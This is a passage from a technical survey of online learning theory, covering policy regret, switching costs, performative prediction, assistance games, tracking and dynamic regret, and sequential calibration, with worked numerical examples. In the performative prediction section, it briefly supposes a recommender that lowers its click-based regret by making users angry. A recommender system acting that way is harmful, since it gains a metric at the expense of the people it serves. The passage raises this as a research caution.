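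EXP3's bound doesn't limit policy regret. Arora and colleagues describe an adversary that simulates EXP3 and sets each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it. With two actions, EXP3 settles near equal probabilities and keeps losing about 0.5 per round. If a player instead repeated one action, that action's loss would shrink towards zero, because the simulated EXP3 would shift probability to the other action.

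### Adversaries that forget

An adversary has memory m if each loss depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Tit-for-tat, for example, has memory 1. Arora and colleagues handle such adversaries by dividing the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The learner repeats one action throughout each block, then gives EXP3 the block's average loss as the loss for a single round.

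After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary no longer remembers the previous block. The remaining losses are exactly those of a player who had taken the same action all along. If R(J) is the regret bound of EXP3 over J rounds, then

Policy regret ≤ τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is EXP3's regret, multiplied by τ because each EXP3 round spans τ real rounds. The second term accounts for the m rounds at the start of each block, and the third for an incomplete block at the end. With blocks of about T^(1/3) rounds, the total is of order T^(2/3).

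A learner that uses blocks of 100 rounds against tit-for-tat has a regret bound of about 26,750 over a million rounds. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.427 per round, while a learner that keeps defecting loses almost 0.8 per round.

Bounded memory is a stronger condition than it may seem. An opponent that defects whenever either player defected in the previous round looks back only one round, but after a single defection by the learner it will defect forever, because it keeps responding to its own last move. Liu and colleagues object to the assumption for this reason. Their version of policy regret also allows comparators that react to the opponent, such as tit-for-tat. They prove that this regret can be sublinear only if there are limits on the memory of both the opponent and the comparator, and on how much the comparator changes over time.

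### When switching has a cost

Changing a supplier or a medical treatment often causes a loss of its own. If every switch adds 1 to the loss, a learner with full feedback can still keep its regret at the order of √(T ln K) with an algorithm that rarely switches. With bandit feedback, the best possible rate rises to the order of K^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, the two rates are about 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and the number of actions. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) proved the lower bound for bandit feedback.

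In their proof, all losses rise and fall together at random, but one action is always better by about T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one action sees the common movement and can't tell whether its action is the better one. It learns something only when it switches and compares the losses before and after.

With a million rounds, the difference is 0.01. Detecting it under noise of order 1 takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 to the learner's loss. Staying with the worse action also adds 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000.

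Dekel and colleagues generate the common movement by adding each round's noise to the value from an earlier round. They find that round by changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0. Over a million rounds, each value is then a sum of at most 20 noise terms, whereas an ordinary random walk would soon take the losses outside the range from 0 to 1. Each switch also gives the learner at most 20 useful comparisons. If the movement were just fresh noise in every round, the learner could average it out without switching often.

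An adversary with a memory of 1 can add loss whenever the learner switches actions, so the T^(2/3) rate for policy regret under bandit feedback is also optimal up to logarithmic factors. Gan (2026) determined those factors for switching costs in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*. The optimal regret is smaller than K^(1/3)T^(2/3) by a factor of order ln(2 + T/K)^(2/3), so playing one action throughout each block is not quite optimal. Gan's learner switches at random times within blocks and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a switch.

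*The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and colleagues, 2026) determines which kinds of feedback avoid the higher rate. Regret stays at the order of √T, up to logarithmic factors, if in every pair of actions, taking at least one reveals the losses of both. For example, a factory that can inspect each product or ship it unchecked meets this condition, because inspecting a product shows how both options would have turned out, even though shipping it shows nothing.

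The learner ships by default and starts an inspection phase with probability about 1/√T in each round. It continues each phase as long as inspecting has had a lower total loss than shipping since the phase began. Compared with shipping throughout, a phase adds at most one unit of loss and two switches. If each switch counts as one unit, the roughly 1,000 phases in a million rounds add at most about 3,000 units.

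### Systems that shape their own data

Recommenders and forecasts affect the people whose behaviour they predict. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students with a low predicted chance of graduating. The help makes those students more likely to graduate, so the prediction changes the outcome.

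Farina and Perdomo prove that low regret still provides a guarantee however people react to the model. Suppose a developer saves the model from every round of a deterministic no-regret learner and deploys one of them at random for each case. On the data that this mixture produces, no single model does better on average than the mixture by more than the learner's regret per round. Farina and Perdomo call such a mixture "performatively stable".

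This type of stability can prevent runaway feedback. Suppose an app forecasts how busy a road will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). If the forecast is above 1/2, all drivers avoid the road. Otherwise they all take it. An app that retrains only on the latest day alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every day. An app that forecasts the average of all past days settles near 1/2, with a squared error of about 1/4, the lowest possible in this example.

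But stability has the same flaw as ordinary regret, because it compares other models on data that the deployed mixture produced. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models users who come to like whatever a recommender shows them. Suppose a video app shows only comedy, and its users like 60% of the comedies. They would like 30% of documentaries at first, but 90% after watching them for a while. Always showing comedy is stable and has zero regret, even though users would eventually have liked documentaries more.

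*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) instead compares the deployed models with the model that would do best on the data its own deployment would produce. This is easier than an ordinary bandit problem because each deployment provides a whole sample of data, which the learner can also use to test other models. The learner still has to explore how people react to different models.

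Policy regret would count the missed opportunity with documentaries, but it is a risky target for a recommender. If angry users click on more videos, a system that minimises policy regret measured in clicks can lower that regret by making users angry.

### An assistant and a human who learn together

In an assistance game, a person knows what they want, and an AI assistant has to infer it from what the person does. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version with T rounds. Before play begins, nature fixes a list of preferences, one per round. In each round:

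1. The human sees the current preference and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees this action, but not the preference, and takes its own action.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on both actions and the preference.

Assistance regret compares the total reward of the human and the assistant with that of the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight. The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy assigns a response to each human action. The best pair is therefore a shared code that both sides would have used from the start.

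With 10 preferences, 5 human actions and 10 assistant actions, there are about a trillion such pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid searching them all because each further response available to the assistant adds less value than the one before. This property allows fast algorithms that compete with 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, they prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction with sublinear regret. If the best pair earns 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average reward approaches about 0.57 per round.

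The human's algorithm uses past preferences to choose a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the assistant. The human follows their own policy, and the algorithm changes the pair only about √T times. The assistant runs a separate bandit learner for each human action, and each learner can track a changing best response. A learner's regret against a target that changes S times is of order √(TS). Because the human's plan changes about √T times, S is of order √T and the regret is of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

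If both sides agree on a code in advance, the rate improves to √T, again up to logarithmic factors. Whenever the plan changes, the human plays a prearranged random sequence of actions as a signal and then spells out the assistant's new policy. In the million-round example above, this takes about 26 rounds per change. The guarantee requires the human to follow the algorithm exactly, which real people are unlikely to do.

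The √T lower bound comes from a game in which the human has only one possible action, so the assistant learns nothing from that action and must guess which of two preferences the human has in each round. Suppose one preference occurs in either 50.5% or 49.5% of 10,000 rounds on average. The expected counts are 5,050 and 4,950, but chance typically moves a count by 50, so the assistant can't reliably tell which case it is in. Its regret is therefore of order √T in at least one case.

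This lower bound applies to regret against the full reward of the best pair. In the same game, random guessing earns half of the possible reward, which is more than 63% of what the best pair earns. The proof therefore doesn't show that √T is optimal for the 63% version, which the algorithm achieves.

The √T guarantee requires the preferences to be fixed in advance. Suppose there are three preferences but only two human actions, and the assistant earns a reward only by guessing the preference. If nature can react to past play, it can always choose a preference that the pair gets right at most half of the time. In hindsight, some fixed code would have been right in at least two thirds of the rounds, so regret is at least T/6. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an assistant whose suggestions change what the person wants, but this proof relies on hostile choices of preferences and doesn't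 show that mild influence would cause linear regret.

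## Can a learner keep up when the best rule changes?

Ordinary regret compares the learner with one rule followed throughout, so it can stay low even if the learner is wrong for months after a change. Suppose Hedge combines two weather forecasters over 364 days. Forecaster A is always right for the first 182 days and always wrong afterwards, and forecaster B is the reverse. With a learning rate of about 0.12, which suits 364 rounds, Hedge makes an expected 5.9 mistakes before the change and 176.6 after it. Each forecaster makes 182 mistakes over the whole period, so Hedge's regret is only 0.5.

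Hedge is slow for the same reason as in the spam example. A's lead of 182 mistakes shrinks by only one a day, so Hedge still follows A with more than 90% probability 160 days after the change.

Other low-regret learners have the same problem. *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2009) considers a learner that guesses the average of all past numbers. If the right number is 1 for the first half of the game and −1 for the second, the learner's guess falls only to 0 by the end.

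Tracking regret addresses this by comparing the learner with the best sequence of experts that switches at most k times, instead of with one fixed expert. A sequence that switches once, from A to B, makes no mistakes, so Hedge's tracking regret in this example is 182.5.

### Fixed Share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, proposed an algorithm called Fixed Share, which adds one step to Hedge. After each round:

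1. Multiply each expert's weight by e^(−ηℓ), and divide by the sum of the weights, as in Hedge.
2. Take a fraction α of every expert's weight, and divide the total equally among all N experts.

Every expert therefore always has a weight of at least α/N, so even one that has been wrong for years can regain the lead quickly. For the two forecasters, α = 0.0055 and η = 0.55 suit about one change a year. The expected mistakes are then:

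| Learner | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 5.9 | 176.6 |
| Fixed Share | 2.7 | 10.0 |

By the tenth day after the change, Fixed Share gives B more weight than A.

The regret bound comes from viewing Fixed Share as Hedge with a much larger set of experts, one for every possible sequence of choices. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, there are 10^20,000 such sequences. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) explains that Fixed Share is exponential weighting over all of them, with each sequence's starting weight equal to its probability under a random process. The process picks the first expert at random. In each later round, it keeps the same expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws again from all N.

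Fixed Share needs only N weights, one per expert, because all sequences that use the same expert in a given round have the same loss in that round and the same chances of switching in the next. The algorithm therefore only has to track their combined weight. With α = 0 it is ordinary Hedge, and with α = 1 it returns to equal weights after every round, so it learns nothing from past losses.

Hedge's proof also works with unequal starting weights. If a sequence starts with a share π of the weight, regret against it is at most ln(1/π)/η + ηT/8. For a sequence with k switches,

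ln(1/π) ≤ (k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α)).

The first term is the cost of finding the right k + 1 experts, and the other two are the cost of not knowing when the switches happen. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, show that the best choice of α and η gives

Tracking regret ≤ √(½ T(k + 1)(ln N + ln(eT/(k + 1)))).

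Under log loss, the ηT/8 term disappears and regret is only of order k ln N + k ln(T/k), the form of Herbster and Warmuth's original bound.

### Low regret on every interval

Tuning Fixed Share requires guessing how often the best expert will change. Hazan and Seshadhri instead sought low regret on every contiguous stretch of rounds. Interval regret, which they call adaptive regret, is the largest regret over any such stretch, measured against the best comparator for that stretch.

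One algorithm starts a new copy of an ordinary low-regret learner in every round. Each copy ignores data from before it started. A weighting scheme similar to Fixed Share combines the copies and gives each new one a small initial weight. If the best rule changes in round 183, the copy that starts in that round has no outdated data and soon gains influence.

Keeping every copy would take too much computing time, so the algorithm discards most of them on a fixed schedule. A copy started in round 7 lasts about 5 rounds, and one started in round 64 lasts about 257. The number of active copies grows only logarithmically with time, yet for any stretch of rounds that ends now, at least one active copy started in the first half of that stretch.

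Hazan and Seshadhri tested the method on portfolios drawn from 50 S&P 500 stocks over 1,000 trading days. It raised the annual yield by one to two percentage points compared with the same learner without restarts, though the test used a single historical dataset.

A limit on interval regret may still allow total failure on short stretches. If the limit is 100, the learner may be wrong 100 times in a row while the best expert is always right. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015), Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz therefore require regret of about √n, up to logarithmic factors, on every stretch of n rounds. They run copies of a learning algorithm on blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, so 14 copies are active in round 10,000. The weights of copies on shorter blocks change faster.

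Any stretch can be divided into a few such blocks. Rounds 1 to 30, for example, consist of the blocks 1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–23, 24–27, 28–29 and 30. In any stretch, the blocks get shorter so quickly towards both ends that their regrets add up to at most a constant times the square root of the stretch's length.

A regret bound of C√n on every stretch of n rounds also limits tracking regret. If the best rule changes k times in T rounds, adding the bounds for the k + 1 stretches between changes gives a total of at most C√(T(k + 1)). The learner doesn't need to know k. But the constants in the proof are large. For 10,000 rounds, the bound that Daniely and colleagues state is larger than the length of every stretch, so it guarantees nothing until the game is much longer.

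The two approaches are closely related. In the talk *A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret*, Adamskiy (2014) reported that restarting learners and combining their predictions "turned out to be Fixed Share".

Daniely and colleagues also prove that no learner can have this kind of guarantee under bandit feedback. Suppose one action always has a loss of 0.5 and another a loss of 1. A learner with regret of at most 1,000 over a million rounds can try the worse action at most 2,000 times on average. If the rounds are split into 4,000 stretches of 250, there is at least one stretch in which the learner probably never tries that action. An adversary can lower the action's loss to 0 during that stretch, and the learner will probably not notice. Weaker guarantees are still possible, since a bandit version of Fixed Share has sublinear tracking regret if the best action changes rarely.

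### Ten changes in 10,000 rounds

Suppose there are 100 experts and the best one changes 10 times in 10,000 rounds. For Fixed Share, α = 0.001 and η = 0.32 are good choices, and they make ln(1/π) about 130. Regret against the best sequence of 11 experts is then at most about 805, or 0.08 per round. A learner that knew when the changes would happen could restart Hedge at each one and have regret of at most 503, so not knowing adds about 300 to the bound.

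A learner that allows for change has a weaker guarantee when the best expert stays the same. With the same settings, Fixed Share's regret against a single expert is at most about 446, compared with 152 for Hedge.

The analysis of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also implies a recovery time. At the start of any stretch, every expert has a weight of at least α/N, so the learner's expected loss over the next n rounds exceeds that of the best expert for those rounds by at most

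ln(N/α)/η + n(η/8 + ln(1/(1 − α))/η), which is about 36 + 0.043n.

If the new best expert's error rate is lower than the old one's by g, a learner that kept following the old expert would make gn extra mistakes in n rounds. That total eventually exceeds the bound, and the table shows the most rounds the learner could follow the old expert before it does.

| Difference in error rates (g) | Longest possible delay |
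|---|---|
| 100 percentage points | 38 rounds |
| 50 points | 79 rounds |
| 20 points | 230 rounds |
| 10 points | 630 rounds |
| 5 points | More than 5,000 rounds |

If the changes are evenly spaced, they are about 909 rounds apart, so the learner is guaranteed to react before the next change if the new expert is better by 10 points, but not if it is better by 5. Small differences take longer to detect because they are hard to tell apart from luck. Hedge's delay would depend on how far ahead the old expert was, and after a long period of stability it could last thousands of rounds.

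### Online gradient descent

Often the learner picks a point x from a continuous set instead of choosing among separate experts. For example, x could be the amount of electricity to generate. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, studied this problem for convex losses. A smooth loss, such as squared error, is convex if its graph never falls below any of its tangent lines. The set of points must also be convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

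Online gradient descent takes a small step downhill after each round:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − ηgₜ)

Here gₜ is the gradient (the slope) of the round's loss at xₜ, and η is the step size. If the step leaves the allowed set, Π moves the result to the nearest allowed point.

The regret proof tracks the squared distance between the learner and a fixed comparator u. Let D be the largest distance between two allowed points, and G the steepest possible slope. Expanding the square gives

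‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2ηgₜ · (xₜ − u) + η²G².

The projection Π can only bring the learner closer to u, so it doesn't affect this inequality. By convexity, the learner's excess loss fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) is at most gₜ · (xₜ − u). So whenever the learner loses much more than u, its next step brings it closer to u. Rearranging gives

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ (‖xₜ − u‖² − ‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖²)/(2η) + ηG²/2.

In the sum over all rounds, the distances cancel except for the first and last, which leaves

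Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηTG²/2.

A step size of D/(G√T) gives a bound of DG√T. If D and G are both 1, the bound is 100 after 10,000 rounds. Neural networks are trained with similar steps, but their loss isn't convex, so this bound doesn't apply.

### Comparators that move

Dynamic regret compares the learner with a sequence of points u₁, …, u_T, which may differ from round to round. The path length P is the total distance that this comparator travels:

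P = ‖u₂ − u₁‖ + ‖u₃ − u₂‖ + … + ‖u_T − u_(T−1)‖

Path length also captures gradual drift, which a count of switches does not. A comparator that makes ten jumps of distance 1 has a path length of 10, and so does one that moves back and forth in 10,000 steps of 0.001.

When the comparator moves, the distances in the proof no longer cancel exactly. A move of length m changes the squared distance to the learner by at most 2Dm, so all the moves together add at most DP/η to the bound:

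Dynamic regret ≤ D²/(2η) + DP/η + ηTG²/2.

With D = G = 1, T = 10,000 and P = 10, a step size of 0.01, the right choice for a fixed comparator, gives a regret bound of 1,100. Raising the step size to 0.046 lowers this bound to 458, but raises the bound against a fixed comparator from 100 to 240. The right step size depends on P, which the learner doesn't know.

Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, solve this by running several copies of gradient descent, each with twice the step size of the last. The learner treats the copies as experts, combines them using exponential weights, and plays the weighted average of their points. Some copy always has nearly the right step size. For 10,000 rounds, eight copies are enough, and the dynamic regret in this example is at most about 840.

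In general, their bound is of order √(T(1 + P)), and Zhang and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on this order. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2024) shows that a bound based on the sum of squared moves is impossible in general. Such a bound would be useful when the comparator moves in many small steps, because the sum is only 0.01 for the comparator that takes 10,000 steps of 0.001.

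### Does low interval regret imply low dynamic regret?

Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) prove in *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret* that optimal interval regret does not in general imply optimal dynamic regret. The implication seems plausible because one could divide time into stretches during which the comparator barely moves and apply the interval guarantee to each.

In the counterexample, the learner chooses points in a disc, and the comparator alternates between two nearby points on the disc's edge. The loss in each round is lowest at the comparator's current point. Because the edge is curved, no single point in the disc is ideal for both positions. Over a long stretch, a fixed comparator therefore does somewhat worse than the moving one. Using short stretches avoids this problem, but the regrets from so many stretches add up to a large total.

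Wang and colleagues construct a sequence of decisions whose regret is at most √n on every stretch of n rounds, but whose dynamic regret is of order P^(2/5)T^(3/5), where P is the path length and T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 for a million rounds and a path length of 10, while the optimal order gives about 3,200.

If the learner chooses from a set with flat sides and corners, low interval regret implies low dynamic regret for linear losses, because any moving point in the set can be written as a mixture of fixed corners with changing weights. This includes prediction with experts, where each corner puts all the weight on one expert. The constant in the bound depends on the set's shape, and the bound becomes useless for a polygon with so many sides that it is nearly a disc.

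Wang and colleagues also extended the implication to any bounded convex set. They run an interval-regret algorithm on a larger ball around the set, move each of its choices to the nearest allowed point, and adjust the losses so that leaving the set never helps. The fixed comparator for each stretch may now lie outside the original set, where its losses can be low enough to make up for not moving. The resulting learner has dynamic regret of order √(T(1 + P)), up to logarithmic factors.

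A learner can have both guarantees at once. *Parameter-Free Interval-Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) bounds expected regret against moving comparators on every fixed interval, even when the learner sees noisy gradients with occasional very large errors. The learner doesn't need to know the steepest slope or the amount of noise in advance.

### When the best rule keeps changing

If the comparator may change in every round, no learner can guarantee sublinear regret. On T fair coin flips, a comparator that switches between "always 0" and "always 1" can be right every time, while any learner makes T/2 mistakes on average.

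Slower change can have the same effect if it never stops. Suppose the comparator may switch between the two rules once every 100 rounds. In 100 fair flips, the better rule makes about 4 fewer mistakes than the learner on average, so no learner can guarantee regret below 0.04 per round. Fixed Share guarantees regret of at most about 0.18 per round. Neither figure falls as the game gets longer, because what the learner has learned may be out of date after 100 rounds. Regret per round can approach zero only if the changes become rarer over time.

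## Can forecasts match observed frequencies on any sequence?

A forecaster is calibrated if its forecasts match observed frequencies. For example, rain should fall on about 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A forecaster can guarantee calibration on every sequence, even if the best rule keeps changing. Calibration compares forecasts only with outcomes, so it needs no comparator class.

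To measure calibration, one groups the days by forecast and compares the number of rainy days in each group with the number that the forecast implied:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days implied | Actual rainy days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

The calibration error is the sum of the gaps, which is 8 here, or 0.08 per day. If n(p) is the number of rounds with forecast p, and m(p) is the number of those rounds in which the event happened, then

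Calibration error = Σ over p of |m(p) − p · n(p)|.

Gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, so the calibration error is 8 even though the forecasts in the table imply 41 rainy days in total and there were 39. The goal is a calibration error that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

### Why the forecaster must randomise

As with regret, an adversary can defeat any deterministic forecaster by predicting its next forecast. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives a version in which the adversary makes the day dry if the forecast chance of rain is above 50% and rainy otherwise. Days with the same forecast then always have the same weather, so the gap between the predicted and actual number of rainy days for that forecast grows by at least 1/2 each time it is used. After T rounds, the calibration error is at least T/2.

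In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a randomised forecaster can keep its expected calibration error to the order of T^(2/3) on every sequence. As before, the adversary must not see the current random draw. According to Hart's *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022), editors repeatedly rejected Foster and Vohra's paper without review because they thought the result "cannot be true". It appeared seven years after the technical report.

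*Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) gives an example that helps explain the result. Suppose it has rained on 38 of the 100 days with a forecast of 40%, and on 62 of the 100 days with a forecast of 60%. Each count differs from its forecast by 2 days, so the total calibration error is 4. For the next day, the forecaster flips a coin to choose between 40% and 60%. If it rains, a forecast of 40% lowers the error by 0.6 and a forecast of 60% raises it by 0.4. If it stays dry, a forecast of 60% lowers the error by 0.6 and a forecast of 40% raises it by 0.4. Either way, the expected error falls by 0.1, although the forecaster knows nothing about the next day's weather. This method requires a suitable pair of past gaps, so it isn't a complete algorithm.

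### Hart's minimax proof

Hart found a short proof of the theorem in 1995. It first gives the forecaster information that a real forecaster wouldn't have, and then removes it:

1. Fix the number of rounds T, and allow only N evenly spaced forecasts. Each side then has finitely many deterministic strategies.
2. Suppose the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, including how it randomises. It can then calculate the true chance of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed forecast.
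3. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 1/(2N), so it adds at most T/(2N) to the calibration error.
4. Luck adds the rest. Over n days with the same forecast, the number of rainy days differs from the sum of their true chances by at most ½√n on average. The total over all N forecasts is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, and it is then ½√(NT).
5. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, now removes the need to know the adversary's strategy. In a finite game with randomised strategies, if a player has a good enough reply to every strategy of the opponent, then the player also has a single strategy that does equally well against all of them.

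Hart points out that this last step would normally be a logical error, just as the fact that every child has a mother doesn't imply that someone is the mother of all children. The step is valid here only because the game is finite and both sides may randomise.

The rate T^(2/3) comes from the choice of N. More forecast values reduce the rounding error but leave fewer days for each value, which increases the error from luck. The two terms are equal when N is T^(1/3). With a million rounds, the forecaster uses 100 values (0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%). Each term is then at most 5,000, so the expected calibration error is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

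The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists but does not give a method for finding it. Other proofs provide algorithms. In one of these, published in 1999, Foster treats the gap for each forecast value as one coordinate of a vector payoff and applies Blackwell's theorem.

### How small can the error be?

Fair coin flips force a calibration error of order √T, since the best forecast is always 50% and the number of heads usually differs from T/2 by about that much. For two decades nobody could prove a higher lower bound, because a forecaster can often reduce its error by predicting something other than the true probability.

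Suppose the chance of rain is 1% for 10,000 days, then 2% for the next 10,000, and so on up to 100%. A forecaster that always announces the true chance ends with a calibration error of about 3,100 on average. One that announces 50.5% every day ends with only about 330, because its error is a single gap between forecast and observed rainy days, in which surpluses and shortfalls cancel, rather than the sum of 100 separate gaps.

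A forecaster can also cover up past errors. Suppose it has rained on 40 of the 100 days with a forecast of 50%, so the error is 10 days, and the forecaster now knows that it will rain on each of the next 20 days. An honest forecast of 100% on those days leaves the error at 10, but if the forecaster keeps forecasting 50%, the record becomes 60 rainy days out of 120 and the error disappears.

Qiao and Valiant found an adversary that counters both tactics. It can stop early against the forecaster that always announces 50.5%, after 250,000 days, when only about 13% of days have been rainy and the error is above 90,000. If every later day is dry, the forecaster can never undo that error. The adversary counters cover-ups by moving the chance of rain in the direction that makes them harder. If too few of the 50% days have been rainy, it makes later days drier, so that announcing 50% again would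 widen the gap.

They turned this contest into the sign-preservation game. The board is a row of cells, each representing a chance of rain, from low to high. In each round the adversary picks an empty cell, and the forecaster marks it with a plus (too much rain) or a minus (too little). A plus disappears if the adversary later picks a cell to its left, because the forecaster can use drier days to offset the excess rain. A minus disappears if the adversary later picks a cell to its right. The adversary tries to keep as many signs as possible on the board.

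The adversary can preserve all eight signs in eight rounds by bisecting a board of 255 cells. Qiao and Valiant repeat this pattern at different scales and conclude that every forecaster's calibration error is at least of order T^0.528 against a suitable adversary.

Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, changed the game so that the adversary can reuse a cell after its sign has disappeared. They proved that good strategies for either side carry over to forecasting, so a way of placing signs so that few survive gives a forecaster with low error. They used this to prove the first upper bound below T^(2/3), though they didn't specify the exponent. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, even for an oblivious adversary.

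Their forecaster still relied on the minimax theorem. In July, Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gave an algorithm whose total computing time grows roughly like T^(7/2). This is efficient in theory, but a million rounds would take at least 10²¹ steps, ignoring constants. In October, Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, proved the first bound with an explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294, again using the minimax theorem.

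The table shows the size of each bound for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Bound | Order | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, from coin flips | T^0.5 | 1,000 |
| Lower, Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Lower, Dagan and colleagues | T^0.54389 | 1,830 |
| Upper, Dai and Fishelson | T^0.66294 | 9,500 |
| Upper, Foster and Vohra | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

The newest upper bound is only 5% below the one from 1998, and the constants could easily reverse that difference. Its importance is theoretical, since it rules out 2/3 as the true exponent. The true exponent lies between 0.544 and 0.663.

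Smooth calibration error is less sensitive to small changes in the forecasts than ordinary calibration error, because it treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. Ordinary calibration error treats 50% and 50.001% as unrelated. If it rains on half of the days, a constant forecast of 50% has no ordinary calibration error, but adding a different tiny amount each day raises the error to about T/2, because each forecast value is then used only once. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that the best possible rate for smooth calibration error is √T.

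### Weather that changes only a little

The T^(2/3) guarantee holds for any weather. If the chance of rain is the same every day, a much simpler forecaster has an error of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It divides time into periods that double in length and forecasts the average from all earlier periods, but it fails if the chance of rain changes.

In May 2026, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, presented a forecaster that covers the range between these extremes. They measure change in two ways. C is the sum, over all rounds, of the distance between that round's chance of rain and the median chance. W is the number of stretches within which the chance stays constant. Up to logarithmic factors, the calibration error is at most of the order of the smaller of

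√T + (TC)^(1/3) and √(WT).

The forecaster doesn't need to know C or W in advance. For a million days, without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound has these values:

| Chance of rain | C | W | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same every day | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 30% in the first half, 50% in the second | 100,000 | 2 | 1,400 |
| Different every day, on average 0.1 points from the median | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
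| Arbitrary | Up to 500,000 | Up to 1,000,000 | 8,900 |

Both measures are useful. C is large after a single lasting change, even though the forecaster has only two values to learn, while W is large if the chance fluctuates slightly every day.

### What calibration gives a user

People use forecasts to make decisions, and calibration lets them act as if the stated probabilities were correct. Suppose a commuter without protection has a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. With a raincoat, the loss is 0.5 if it rains and 0.2 if it doesn't, and with an umbrella it is always 0.4. The commuter trusts the forecast and makes the choice with the lowest expected loss under it.

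| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Choice | Total cost | Lowest possible cost with one choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | No protection | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 100 | 20 | Raincoat | 26 | 20 (no protection) |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | Umbrella | 40 | 40 |

The commuter's regret is negative because the total loss is 66, and the best constant choice, a raincoat every day, would have given a loss of 96. But the commuter would have had a total loss of 60 by going without protection on every raincoat day. Swap regret measures such missed improvements by comparing the user's total loss with the loss under the best rule of the form "whenever you took action a, take action b instead", with a separate replacement for each action.

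If the forecasts had been calibrated, replacing one choice with another would not have helped, because the best choice for a 40% chance of rain is also the best choice for a group of days on which it rains 40% of the time. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) notes that the converse also holds, so forecasts are perfectly calibrated exactly when nobody who trusts them has swap regret in any decision problem.

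Hu and Wu show that a user of imperfect forecasts whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 has swap regret of at most twice the calibration error. The forecaster in Hart's proof therefore guarantees every such user an expected swap regret of at most 0.02 per decision over a million rounds, without information about what the users are deciding.

Calibration error can overstate the harm to users. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%, and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 60%. The calibration error is 0.2 per day, but someone who carries an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not makes the right choice for both forecasts. Hu and Wu use this difference between calibration error and harm to design a forecaster that keeps every user's swap regret to the order of √T log T, which is slower growth than any forecaster can guarantee for calibration error.

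The connection between calibration and swap regret also implies a limit on how quickly forecasts can become calibrated. *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* (2025) considers forecasts over many possible outcomes. If a forecaster could become calibrated quickly in this setting, its users could reduce their swap regret faster than a known lower bound allows. The number of rounds needed for a calibration error of ε per round can therefore grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε.

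### U-calibration

Forecasts can be useful to every user even with a weaker guarantee than low swap regret. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, define U-calibration error as the largest ordinary regret of any user who has bounded payoffs and trusts the forecasts. This regret compares the user's payoff with what the same user would have received by acting every day on the overall frequency of rain.

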